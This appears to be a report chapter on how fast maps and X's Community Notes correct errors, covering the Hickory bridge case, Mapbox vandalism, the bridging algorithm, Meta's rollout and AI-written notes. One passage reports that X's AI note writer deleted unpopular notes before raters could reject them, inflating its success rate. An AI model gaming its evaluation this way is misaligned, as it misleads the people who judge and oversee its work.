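None of these detectors can find a road that has changed since somebody mapped it. Measuring how long such a change takes to appear on the map requires a dated list of real-world changes. Levente Juhász of Florida International University got one from the state's transport department, which records when its highway projects finish. In an experiment published in Minghini, Ludwig and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Academic Track* (2021), he compared those dates with the date of the first OpenStreetMap edit that showed each change.

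Mappers had added 20 of the 23 new roads, ramps and roundabouts. The median delay was 45 days, but a few very long delays raised the mean to 133. Mappers took just over a year to add one roundabout. The three missing projects were finished only in October 2020, so mappers may well have added them later.

Road widenings fared much worse. Mappers had recorded 21 of 44, with a median delay of 147 days. Like Magnus's median for his fibs, this one leaves out the cases nobody had dealt with, which here were more than half of the total.

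The difference probably arises because people notice a missing road more than a missing lane. A driver on a new road that isn't on the map sees their position marker crossing an empty field, while a missing lane bothers almost nobody. In some cases, mappers added a road before its official date because traffic was already using it while crews finished the work.

Juhász studied new and enlarged state-funded highways, which have a lot of traffic and an official completion date. It may be harder to learn that a road has disappeared. American volunteers have spent years removing washed-out bridges that entered OpenStreetMap with a bulk import of government road data. Such a bridge can stay on the map for a long time before a local notices the error.

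### The bridge in Hickory

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through a neighbourhood he didn't know. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His truck fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek and overturned, and he drowned. State troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*).

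Anyone can propose a correction to Google Maps with the "Suggest an edit" feature. Google then decides privately whether to make the change, and other users cannot see the suggestion or the outcome. The court filing includes emails showing that a resident used the feature on 22 September 2020 to report that the bridge had washed away, and that she wrote again on 11 November. Both times Google replied that it was reviewing her report. The suit claims that Google did nothing more and that other residents had also warned the company.

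The family's lawyers reported the bridge again in October 2022, after the death. According to the suit, Google Maps still showed a usable road in April 2023. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots of Google Maps and MapQuest and found that only MapQuest showed the break in the road. Google Maps kept showing the crossing until the Thursday after the family sued, according to an account carried by Hiru News. That was 21 September 2023, one day short of three years after the resident's first report.

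Paxson's widow filed the suit on 19 September 2023 in Wake County Superior Court. It accuses Google of negligence, along with the private owners it says were responsible for the bridge. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023), a press release from the family's law firm, gives the case number as 23CV026335-910. A Google spokesperson offered sympathy and told Schoenbaum that the company was reviewing the lawsuit. No ruling, settlement or trial seems to have become public since. The emails are good evidence of when the resident's reports arrived, but what Google did with them remains an allegation, and whether it had a legal duty to act is for the court to decide.

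Nobody was clearly in charge of the bridge either. The state patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained it, and the original developer's company had dissolved. There was no road authority to announce a closure, so a neighbour's report may have been the only warning Google was likely to get. The plaintiffs argue that Google could have worked out that the bridge was impassable anyway, because its traffic data would have shown that nobody had driven across since 2013. A lack of traffic on a quiet private road is weak evidence at first, but after nine years it should have made Google question whether the bridge was still usable.

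Map errors get fixed much faster when they involve a widely known event. A ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, and the whole country knew within hours. The Baltimore Banner reports that people noticed on 4 April that Google Maps had removed the bridge, while the other major navigation apps still showed it. Google therefore took at most nine days to remove this bridge, compared with three years for one that a resident had reported twice.

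For maps, the consequence of each view matters as much as the number of views. A misspelled street name that a million people see does less harm than directions that send one driver toward a missing bridge in the dark. Few people asked for directions along the road in Hickory, so counting only views would make that error look trivial.

A public note would at least have let neighbours, journalists and other map companies see that two warnings had gone unanswered, though it would not have guaranteed a repair, because volunteers can leave notes open too. Even correct data can produce a misleading picture. When OpenStreetMap volunteers discussed the Hickory accident, some found that their website seemed to show the bridge intact when they zoomed out. The data had a gap in the road, but the gap was so short that its two ends appeared to meet on the screen. One mapper then widened it. Others pointed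 out that a navigation program follows the data and would not have sent anyone across.

### The wrong name for New York

On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user replaced the name of New York City with an antisemitic slur and gave several landmarks neo-Nazi names. Volunteers blocked the account and fixed the damage within two hours, which was quick by the measures in the previous section.

On 30 August the slur appeared on maps in Snapchat, Foursquare and the Citi Bike app. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) recounts that people soon traced it to Mapbox, which supplies maps to other businesses and uses OpenStreetMap as one of its sources. A member of the Data Working Group told TechSpot that some companies were still using an old copy of the data.

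Gundersen writes in Mapbox's own account, *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, that the company's software flagged the change and held it for human review, but a reviewer approved it by mistake. Mapbox had blocked all the user's other edits. The software had marked the new label as a change to a major feature, but had not treated the wording as an extra risk, because part of it is a common word in legitimate place names.

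The slur was live for four hours. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, but phones that had already saved the map could go on showing it. The error passed from OpenStreetMap to Mapbox, then to the apps and then to people's phones, and the volunteers who had fixed it on 10 August controlled only OpenStreetMap.

Less shocking errors can last much longer in a copy. In 2018 someone mapped a proposed motorway around Newport in Wales as if it were under construction. Mappers deleted it in 2019 after the government dropped the plan. In January 2021 the road was still on a local travel website that used a Mapbox background, according to *Attributing OSM is not always positive* (SK53, 2021). Someone who saw it there blamed "open source maps" because the page credited OpenStreetMap.

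These complaints often reach people who can't act on them. The Data Working Group's log for the third quarter of 2018 includes a dozen requests to change something outside OpenStreetMap. A group member commented on SK53's post that the group gets many complaints about companies that reuse the data, most often about Facebook's maps. Readers can learn from a credit line where a map came from, but not which company last changed it or who can fix it.

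### Holding edits back

OpenStreetMap publishes its changes every minute, so a company can keep its copy almost current. Frequent updates bring in corrections quickly, but also fresh vandalism. Many companies might therefore prefer to copy the map less often, though this protects them from vandalism less than it seems to.

Suppose a company copies the whole map every $T$ hours, and a piece of vandalism lasts $L$ hours at the source, where $L$ is shorter than $T$. If the timing is random, the chance that the company copies the vandalism is $L/T$. If it does, the vandalism stays in the copy until the next update, $T$ hours later. The average time that it spends in the copy is therefore

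$$\frac{L}{T} \times T = L$$

which doesn't depend on $T$ at all. With weekly updates, a two-hour error has only about a 1.2% chance of getting in, but it then stays for 168 hours. The company has swapped frequent short embarrassments for rare long ones, and every genuine correction now waits three and a half days on average.

A better method is to hold each edit for a set time and release it only if it is still in place at the source. A one-day hold with a final check before release would have kept the slur off Mapbox's maps, because volunteers removed it within two hours. But real changes, such as the loss of a bridge, would also arrive a day late. A company could release reverts immediately, since they restore something it has already accepted. Releasing all deletions immediately would be riskier, because vandals also delete things. One of Tempelmeier and Demidova's examples is a user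 who removed large parts of Munich.

A hold cannot stop errors that nobody at the source notices in time, so companies also vet the edits. According to Gundersen, Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes on an average day in 2018 and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, roughly one for every 1,400 changes. Reviewers who approve almost everything they see can easily approve a bad edit by mistake. After the incident, Mapbox planned to add a second review so that one person's mistake would not be enough to let vandalism through. If a single reviewer missed 1 in 100 of those 50 incidents, one would get through every two days. Two such reviewers who made their mistakes independently would let one through about every 200 days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a second reviewer is more likely than average to miss an edit that the first one missed.

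Mapbox also developed software to detect vandalism in OpenStreetMap itself and assigned staff to monitor and revert bad edits there. Fixing an error there protects every company that copies the map afterwards, including those that don't check it themselves.

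## How does a Community Note correct a post, and how fast?

X users can't edit someone else's post the way they can edit a Wikipedia article or a map, so a Community Note leaves the false statement in place and adds a correction underneath. The correction delay lasts until the note becomes public.

### From a request to a visible note

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on the programme and describes its rules. Contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. At first they can only rate other people's notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, and they can write notes once they have 5.

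Any user can request a note on a post. If enough people do, X alerts the contributors with the best writing records, but they don't have to respond. Contributors can also choose posts themselves. The writer states whether the post is misleading, explains why in a few sentences and usually links to a source. At this stage, only other contributors can see the note, and they rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Contributors also have a tab listing ten posts whose notes need ratings. According to the Community Notes documentation page *Needs Your Help ranking*, the tab should make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate each note.

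Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". If the algorithm finds enough agreement among raters that the note is useful, the status changes to "helpful" and everyone can see the note under the post. If raters judge the note unhelpful, the status changes to "not helpful" and the note stays hidden.

A note can also remain in "needs more ratings" after dozens of people have rated it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, describes a filter called FIRM_REJECT, which holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized. A note with mostly favourable ratings stays hidden if they come mainly from one side. X doesn't mark it "not helpful", because raters from the other side might still support it. The same status therefore covers notes that hardly anyone has read and notes that many people have read and disagreed about.

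A visible note can later disappear. CJR, a journalism review published at Columbia University, describes a note that refuted a story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note was rated "helpful" about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then urged its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it went back to "needs more ratings". The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. Such reversals seem unusual. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that notes generally stayed visible once they had appeared.

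### How the algorithm measures agreement

Birdwatch originally displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and mark down the other side's, so a large enough group could get its way. X then adopted *bridging*, which ranks notes by agreement among people who usually disagree. At its core is a formula that predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

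$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- $\mu$ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- $i_u$ is the rater's generosity. It is positive for someone who tends to rate every note highly.
- $f_u$ is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and $f_n$ is the note's position on the same scale. If both have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if the signs differ, it goes down.
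- $i_n$ is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. This is its helpfulness score.

The algorithm works out all these values from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best predict the ratings people gave, with a penalty for large values so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. To appear under a post, a note needs an $i_n$ above 0.4, according to *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024). The live system applies further rules beyond this basic threshold. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the threshold in X's public code as variable.

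Suppose $\mu = 0.5$ and two raters, neither generous nor harsh ($i_u = 0$), have opposite viewpoints, $f_u = +1$ and $f_u = -1$. A partisan note has $i_n = 0$ and $f_n = 0.5$. The formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the first rater and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the second. The note's score, $i_n$, is 0, so it stays hidden. A broadly liked note has $i_n = 0.45$ and $f_n = 0$. The formula predicts a rating of 0.95 from both raters, and the note's score of 0.45 is above the threshold, so X shows it.

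If 90 people at +1 and 10 people at −1 rate the partisan note as predicted, its average rating is 0.9, almost as high as the other note's 0.95, and a majority vote would approve both. Bridging would still hide the partisan note, because the raters' viewpoints fully explain its high average.

This only works if both sides rate the note. If every rater is at +1 and chooses "helpful", the ratings fit a broadly liked note ($i_n = 0.5$, $f_n = 0$) as well as a partisan one ($i_n = 0$, $f_n = 0.5$). X's design penalizes a large $i_n$ more heavily than a large $f_n$, so it attributes most of the enthusiasm to viewpoint. If the penalty on the square of $i_n$ were five times as heavy, the best fit would be an $i_n$ of about 0.08 and an $f_n$ of about 0.42, and the note would stay hidden even if it were excellent.

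The scale doesn't have to be political. The algorithm uses only how raters have rated notes, and it finds the division that best explains those ratings. An expert consulted by the Oversight Board gave the example of a country that has a clear liberal–conservative divide but whose contributors split over a particular soccer star. The algorithm would then treat agreement between the star's fans and critics as agreement across the country's main divide.

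### Six hours or fourteen days

Published figures for the speed of Community Notes range from six hours to fourteen days, mainly because researchers measure different intervals. The R Street study measures from a note's submission to its first verdict, favourable or not, which leaves out the wait before anyone writes a note. *Commenotes* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes on health posts, both measured that wait.

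Other studies measure the correction latency, which is the time from the post to the visible note. Chuai and colleagues do this, as does *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. The longest figure comes from *Inside X's Community Notes* (2025), by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), and is the average time from a note's submission to its publication.

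| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Note submitted | First verdict | Median 6.3 hours for notes by people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Post published | First note written | Median 9.7 hours |
| *Beyond the Crowd* | Post published | First note written | Median 10.4 hours, then another 7.2 to a verdict |
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | Post published | Note visible | Median 14.3 hours, mean 15.5 |
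| de la Fuente and colleagues | Post published | Note visible | Median over 15 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post published | Note visible | Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues | Post published | Note visible | Mean 24.29 hours |
| DDIA | Note submitted | Note visible | Mean 14 days in 2025, over 100 days in 2022 |

The medians are fairly consistent. On health posts, the median waits for a note to be written and then for a verdict add up to 17.6 hours. That is close to the 18.1 hours that Chuai and colleagues found for the whole process, though the sum of two medians only approximates the median total. When a note appears, it is typically 14 to 18 hours after the post, and more than half of that time may pass before anyone writes it.

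The averages are much higher because a few notes take months. If 95 out of 100 notes become visible in 15 hours and the other five take 270 days, the median is 15 hours but the mean is 14 days. DDIA's figure is therefore compatible with the others, though it is a poor estimate of how long a typical note takes. The fall from over 100 days to 14 may be due more to fewer very late notes than to faster handling of ordinary ones.

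Readers often dispute a post long before anyone writes a note about it. Zhang and colleagues examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that later received notes. By their count, 99.3% of the posts had a reply disputing a factual claim within two hours, and the median time to the first such reply was six minutes. Readers may notice errors that quickly, but the software that identified these replies makes mistakes. The posts received an average of 277 replies in the first two hours, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about three replies per post. The software also found disputing replies within two hours on 79% of posts for which nobody had requested or written a note. The six-minute figure is therefore probably too low. Still, the posts with visible notes attracted far more of these replies than the others, so at least some readers were noticing errors hours before the note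 appeared.

### Most notes never appear

The times to display cover only the notes that X eventually showed, which are about one in ten. X displayed 10.1% of the notes in the data that Chuai and colleagues collected between October 2022 and June 2024. The R Street Institute found a slightly lower share, 8.9%, for notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, excluding those written by AI accounts.

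Raters seldom reject notes. In the R Street data, 68.5% of the human notes that got a verdict were rated "helpful". If these made up 8.9% of all human notes, then about 13% got a verdict (8.9 ÷ 0.685) and only about 4% were rated "not helpful". The other 87% were still waiting for a verdict or held back by the filter. *Beyond the Crowd* found that a similar share of notes on health posts, 87.9%, were labelled "needs more ratings".

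More ratings would help notes that few people have read. The R Street study proposes directing raters to notes by writers whose notes usually succeed, and estimates that this could nearly double the corrections that reach the public. This change would do less for notes that people have read and disagreed about.

The 10% figure is a share of notes, not of false posts. Many posts attract several notes, and only one needs to become visible. People also write notes to argue against a correction, and in the R Street data they classified the post as "not misleading" in 17.6% of notes. A better measure is the share of posts with a proposed note that end up with a visible one, which *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) put at 16.9%. This still leaves out false posts that nobody wrote a note about, and no one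 has a complete list of those.

### What a note does to a post

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,753 received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts before the note appeared. They took any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the note's effect.

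Over the next 48 hours, the noted posts gained 45.7% fewer reposts, 43.5% fewer likes and 14.0% fewer views than their controls. Counting from the time of posting, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.4% for reposts, 13.0% for likes and 5.7% for views, because a note can't undo what happened before it appeared:

$$\text{total reduction} = \text{reduction after the note} \times \text{share still to come}$$

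The share still to come was 11.4 ÷ 45.7, or about 25%, for reposts and 5.7 ÷ 14.0, or about 41%, for views. By the time the average note appeared, a post had already received about three quarters of the reposts and nearly 60% of the views it would have had without a note.

Without a note, the average post in the group would have reached 2.90 million views. About 1.7 million of these, the post's exposure, came before the note. The note prevented about 166,000 views, and roughly a million more came with the correction attached. That correction may be a larger benefit than the prevented views, though nobody knows how many of the viewers read the note. Because a post gets most of its views early, the first few hours of delay add the most exposure, whereas on a Wikipedia page with steady traffic each hour adds about the same amount.

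Chuai and colleagues found a larger reduction in reposts, 62.0% after a note appeared. They used a simpler comparison with matched posts, over a shorter period of 1 to 12 hours after display, and their data ran a year later. They also found that the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% after 21 months. Readers may have come to trust the notes more, or X may have started displaying them more prominently. In both studies, people shared a post much less once it had a note.

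*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* found that about half of all reposts come in the first 5 hours and 80% in the first 16. If a note cuts later reposts by 62%, one that appears after 16 hours prevents about 12% of the total (0.62 × 20%), and one that appears after 5 hours prevents 31% (0.62 × 50%). But only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the time the average post reached half of its 36-hour reposts, after about six hours.

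A note can also lead the author to delete the post. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a visible note roughly doubles the odds of deletion. In their data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of the others. Deletion removes the correction along with the false statement, so anyone who saw the post earlier and comes back to it won't find the note.

### The dispute over bridging

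Supporters of bridging point out that people trust the notes. This matters because a correction does little good if the people who believe the false claim dismiss whoever made it. De la Fuente and colleagues report that people across the political spectrum seem to trust notes, even some users whose own posts have received them. Professional fact-checkers have had more trouble earning trust. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults called fact-checkers biased.

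In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Stephan Mündges argues that bridging lets partisans veto notes they dislike. He writes that accurate notes on very widely seen falsehoods routinely stay hidden because the two sides can't agree, even after thousands of people have voted. The Oversight Board cites research on X's system in which a smaller group, 5–20% of raters acting strategically, could suppress the notes it targeted.

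Suppose an accurate note about a false election claim has $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.4$. For the same two raters as before, the formula predicts ratings of 1.0 from one side and 0.2 from the other. The note stays hidden, like the partisan one, because the formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. X could lower the threshold enough to show this note, but it would then also show partisan notes with a similar pattern of ratings.

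Bridging seems to leave the largest gaps on contested subjects. In the R Street data, X displayed 5.7% of the notes written by people on political topics and 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. De la Fuente and colleagues found that about half of the displayed notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. Political notes might also fail because they are worse, since people may be less careful when writing about their opponents. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes on misleading posts about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. This suggests that bridging blocks many sound corrections, although the group itself judged which notes were accurate.

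Delays do more harm in emergencies. In a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. During that summer's riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the unrest, and only one of them received a note. Some of those posts will have been true or opinion, but surely far more than one was false.

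De la Fuente and colleagues describe a trade-off between trust and coverage. People may trust the notes partly because X shows so few on divisive subjects. If so, showing more would reduce that trust. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by lowering the threshold for showing notes on a random set of posts and measuring the effect on readers' trust.

A network of European fact-checking organizations has proposed a "fast lane", in which the platform would approve professionals' notes automatically or give their votes more weight. This would help most with urgent, checkable claims, but it would bring back the distrust that bridging was meant to avoid. Volunteers already rely on professionals' work. A study by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita found that fact-checking organizations were the third most common kind of source in notes, and that notes citing them appeared about 90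 minutes earlier on average. Maldita has an interest in that result, and the notes may have appeared earlier because people agree more easily on claims that professionals have already checked.

In my-side-against-yours disputes, then, a missing note is weak evidence that a post is true. It may mean only that raters couldn't agree.

### Meta, TikTok and Weibo

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its system on X's published algorithm. Meta limits notes to 500 characters and requires a link to a source, according to *Community Notes*, its description of the feature. A contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. A note can disappear and reappear for two weeks, and then its status locks.

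Meta also notifies some people who reposted or commented on a post before it had a note, so the correction can reach readers who saw the error earlier. The author of the post can ask for different contributors to review the note, which stays up in the meantime. Under the old programme, Meta could reduce the reach of a post that fact-checkers rated false, but a note does not reduce a post's reach.

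According to Mündges, Meta said in September 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. He takes the 50,000 to be published notes. In September 2025, a Meta executive said that contributors had written 15,000 notes and that 6% had been published, which is about 900. If Mündges is right, the number of published notes rose more than fiftyfold in a year.

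Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The gap is mostly due to Meta's software, which automatically extends a fact-checker's label to other posts that make the same claim. Mündges writes that each copy of a post needs its own note, but according to Meta's description, updated two weeks before his article, contributors can agree to extend a note to near-identical posts. The comparison suggests that far more posts carried a warning under the old system, but because the software copies labels, it doesn't show that fact-checkers examined a thousand times as many claims.

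Outsiders can't investigate this much further. X publishes its notes and ratings, but in late 2025 de la Fuente and colleagues found that neither Meta nor TikTok had released its algorithm or comparable data. TikTok's version, Footnotes, is available only in the United States. TikTok reported that about 80,000 users had qualified as contributors when Footnotes launched in July 2025.

On the Chinese social network Weibo, users submit corrections called Annotations, and the company reviews them itself and decides which to display. Weibo does not have to wait for opposing groups to agree, but its users have to trust the company's judgement. Since May 2025 it has paid 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved annotations, and since October 2025 it has let businesses add labelled responses. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 42,853 annotations from August 2023 to July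 2026. They found almost no correlation (0.068) between an annotation's quality and the number of likes, comments and reposts it received, so popularity would be a poor way to choose which ones to show.

Before taking Community Notes abroad, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out. The board replied on 26 March 2026 without endorsing or opposing the expansion. It advised Meta to leave out countries that are in crisis or prolonged conflict, have a history of large disinformation networks, or face persistent obstacles to internet access. It also wanted Meta to keep the program out of repressive countries with weak civil societies until the company could show that it protected contributors' identities.

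The board was also concerned about societies that divide along several lines, such as religion, caste and language. A single scale can't represent all these divisions, and two groups that usually disagree might share a prejudice against a third. The algorithm would then count their agreement as evidence that a note is helpful. The board expressed "serious doubts" about how far notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given how slowly and rarely they appear. Meta had given it only limited figures, in confidence, so it relied largely on research about X.

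The board asked for a report every six months showing how Meta applied these criteria to each country. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it is implementing this recommendation "in part". It promises to keep the board informed and to discuss the form of the reports, but doesn't commit to the six-month schedule.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public can't see any notes yet and professional fact-checking continues. If Meta decides the tests have gone well, it plans to publish notes and move away from fact-checkers in those countries, which could leave contributors with fewer sources to cite. One of the countries is Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled critics. Even before notes are published, the test creates records of who writes and rates them,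 and the board had warned that such records could put contributors in repressive countries at risk.

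## What changes when AI writes the correction notes?

More than half of the wait for a Community Note can pass before anyone writes one. AI can shorten that delay, and since September 2025 X has let AI accounts propose notes alongside people. These accounts have less power than Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, which reverts edits without human approval. Their notes are labeled as AI-written, and human raters still decide through bridging which ones appear.

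In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements. So far, the independent AI accounts have been much more successful than this feature.

### How an AI account gets to write

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules for AI accounts that they helped create as members of X's Community Notes team. A new account writes trial notes that nobody rates, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% of these must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a test for abuse. Another test uses past ratings to predict how helpful people would find the notes. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

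The accounts choose from lists of posts that users have questioned. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The longest has about 24,000, and a single reply asking Grok whether a post is true may be enough to put it there. X then limits how many notes each account can submit, according to its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{not helpful} + \text{undecided}}$$

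Each term is the number of the account's recent notes with that status, excluding undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. An account with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write 500.

Tying an account's daily allowance to its hit rate probably discourages it from writing about subjects that divide raters. Suppose an account has 100 recent notes, 20 helpful and 80 undecided, for a hit rate of 20%. It then writes 100 accurate notes about election rumours, and all of them stay undecided because raters disagree. The hit rate falls to 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, and the daily allowance drops from 500 notes to 50.

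### Twice as likely to appear

The R Street Institute compared the notes that 24 active AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 with human notes from the same months.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share of all notes that appeared | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of notes with a verdict that appeared | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per visible note | 304 | 908 |
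| Median time from submission to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The two success rates differ because they have different denominators. Raters approved 5,673 AI notes, which is 18.0% of all 31,464 but 88.8% of the 6,391 that got a verdict. The lower figure is a note's chance of reaching readers. The higher one is closer to a measure of quality because notes that hardly anyone read don't lower it, but it also excludes notes that split the raters. A writer can inflate it by deleting unpopular notes before raters reject them. X's own AI writer was doing this by June 2026, and if it started earlier, the 88.8% overstates the quality of the AI accounts' notes.

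AI accounts can only write about posts they classify as misleading, whereas some human notes defend the post. This difference explains little of the gap, because even if none of those defences appeared, only about 11% of the remaining human notes would have appeared. The choice of posts may explain more, since people can write about any post, while AI accounts work from posts that other users have already questioned.

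The small difference in speed could be due to chance. The same raters review both kinds of note, so AI can save time only before rating begins. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old when it reached the shortest list and about three hours old when it reached the longest. Miller and colleagues found that X's AI writer, which uses all the lists, was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note.

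Raters seem to prefer AI notes more for their tone and sourcing than for their accuracy. In the R Street data, raters called the note argumentative or biased in 21.2% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 33.3% for human notes. But they called the note incorrect at almost the same rate, 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes.

Raters can also misjudge accuracy. *Beyond the Crowd* found that they had called some incorrect notes on health posts helpful, apparently because they mistook fluent writing for accuracy. AI systems write fluently even when they are wrong, so this weakness matters more as AI writes more of the notes.

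The most common complaint about AI notes, made in 50.6% of unfavourable ratings, was that the post didn't need one. One AI note was correct about where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Nathan Young, who describes building an early AI writer in *World's First AI Community Note*, improved his bot with a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes as unnecessary.

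### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same set of posts, so that differences in which posts each chose would not affect the results. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The comparison covered 1,614 AI notes and 1,332 human notes.

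Here the human notes did better, and 18.0% of them appeared, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because X gave it a post only after enough users had flagged that post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

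Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The average helpfulness score was then 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a modest difference but one unlikely to be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

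The advantage also varied with raters' politics. On the 0-to-1 rating scale, their model estimated that AI notes were about 0.10 ahead among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 ahead among right-leaning ones. Under bridging, higher ratings from one side may not help a note appear.

### Drafts that contributors improve

A Collaborative Note starts when a contributor with a strong writing record flags a post. Grok reads the post, the replies and any existing notes, then drafts a note. If automatic checks reject the draft, Grok tries again, up to ten times. Contributors rate the published draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system selects the suggestions to use and may issue a new version, which it treats as a separate note. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

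*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Only 1.8% of those versions reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Counting versions separately makes the result look a little worse than it is, but even if every successful version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received a visible Collaborative Note.

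Human feedback improved the drafts. The final versions scored higher on average than the first ones. The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 4% of those that objected to the use of AI.

Too few people rated the Collaborative Notes. These notes had a median of 5 raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for notes written by AI alone and 23 for human notes, and a note effectively needs 10 ratings to appear. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Ratings don't carry over between versions, so an improved note can lose most of the support it had gathered. De and colleagues suggest using ratings from people who rate several versions to estimate how everyone else would respond to the latest one.

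The posts themselves may explain some of the shortage. About three quarters of those with a Collaborative Note had no other proposed note, so many of them were probably posts that few contributors had seen or cared about. Even a low success rate is a gain on posts that would otherwise have had no correction.

### The screenshot from Los Angeles

In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a new batch of results. *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026) reports the Associated Press's explanation that its automated feed had updated some candidates' totals before Pratt's. The complete update gave him 21,870 votes. His total lagged for about a minute, and someone took a screenshot during that time.

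Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, examined 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Collaborative Note on one widely seen post said the results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did". The AI had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but not that Pratt had really received no votes. Grok later corrected the note.

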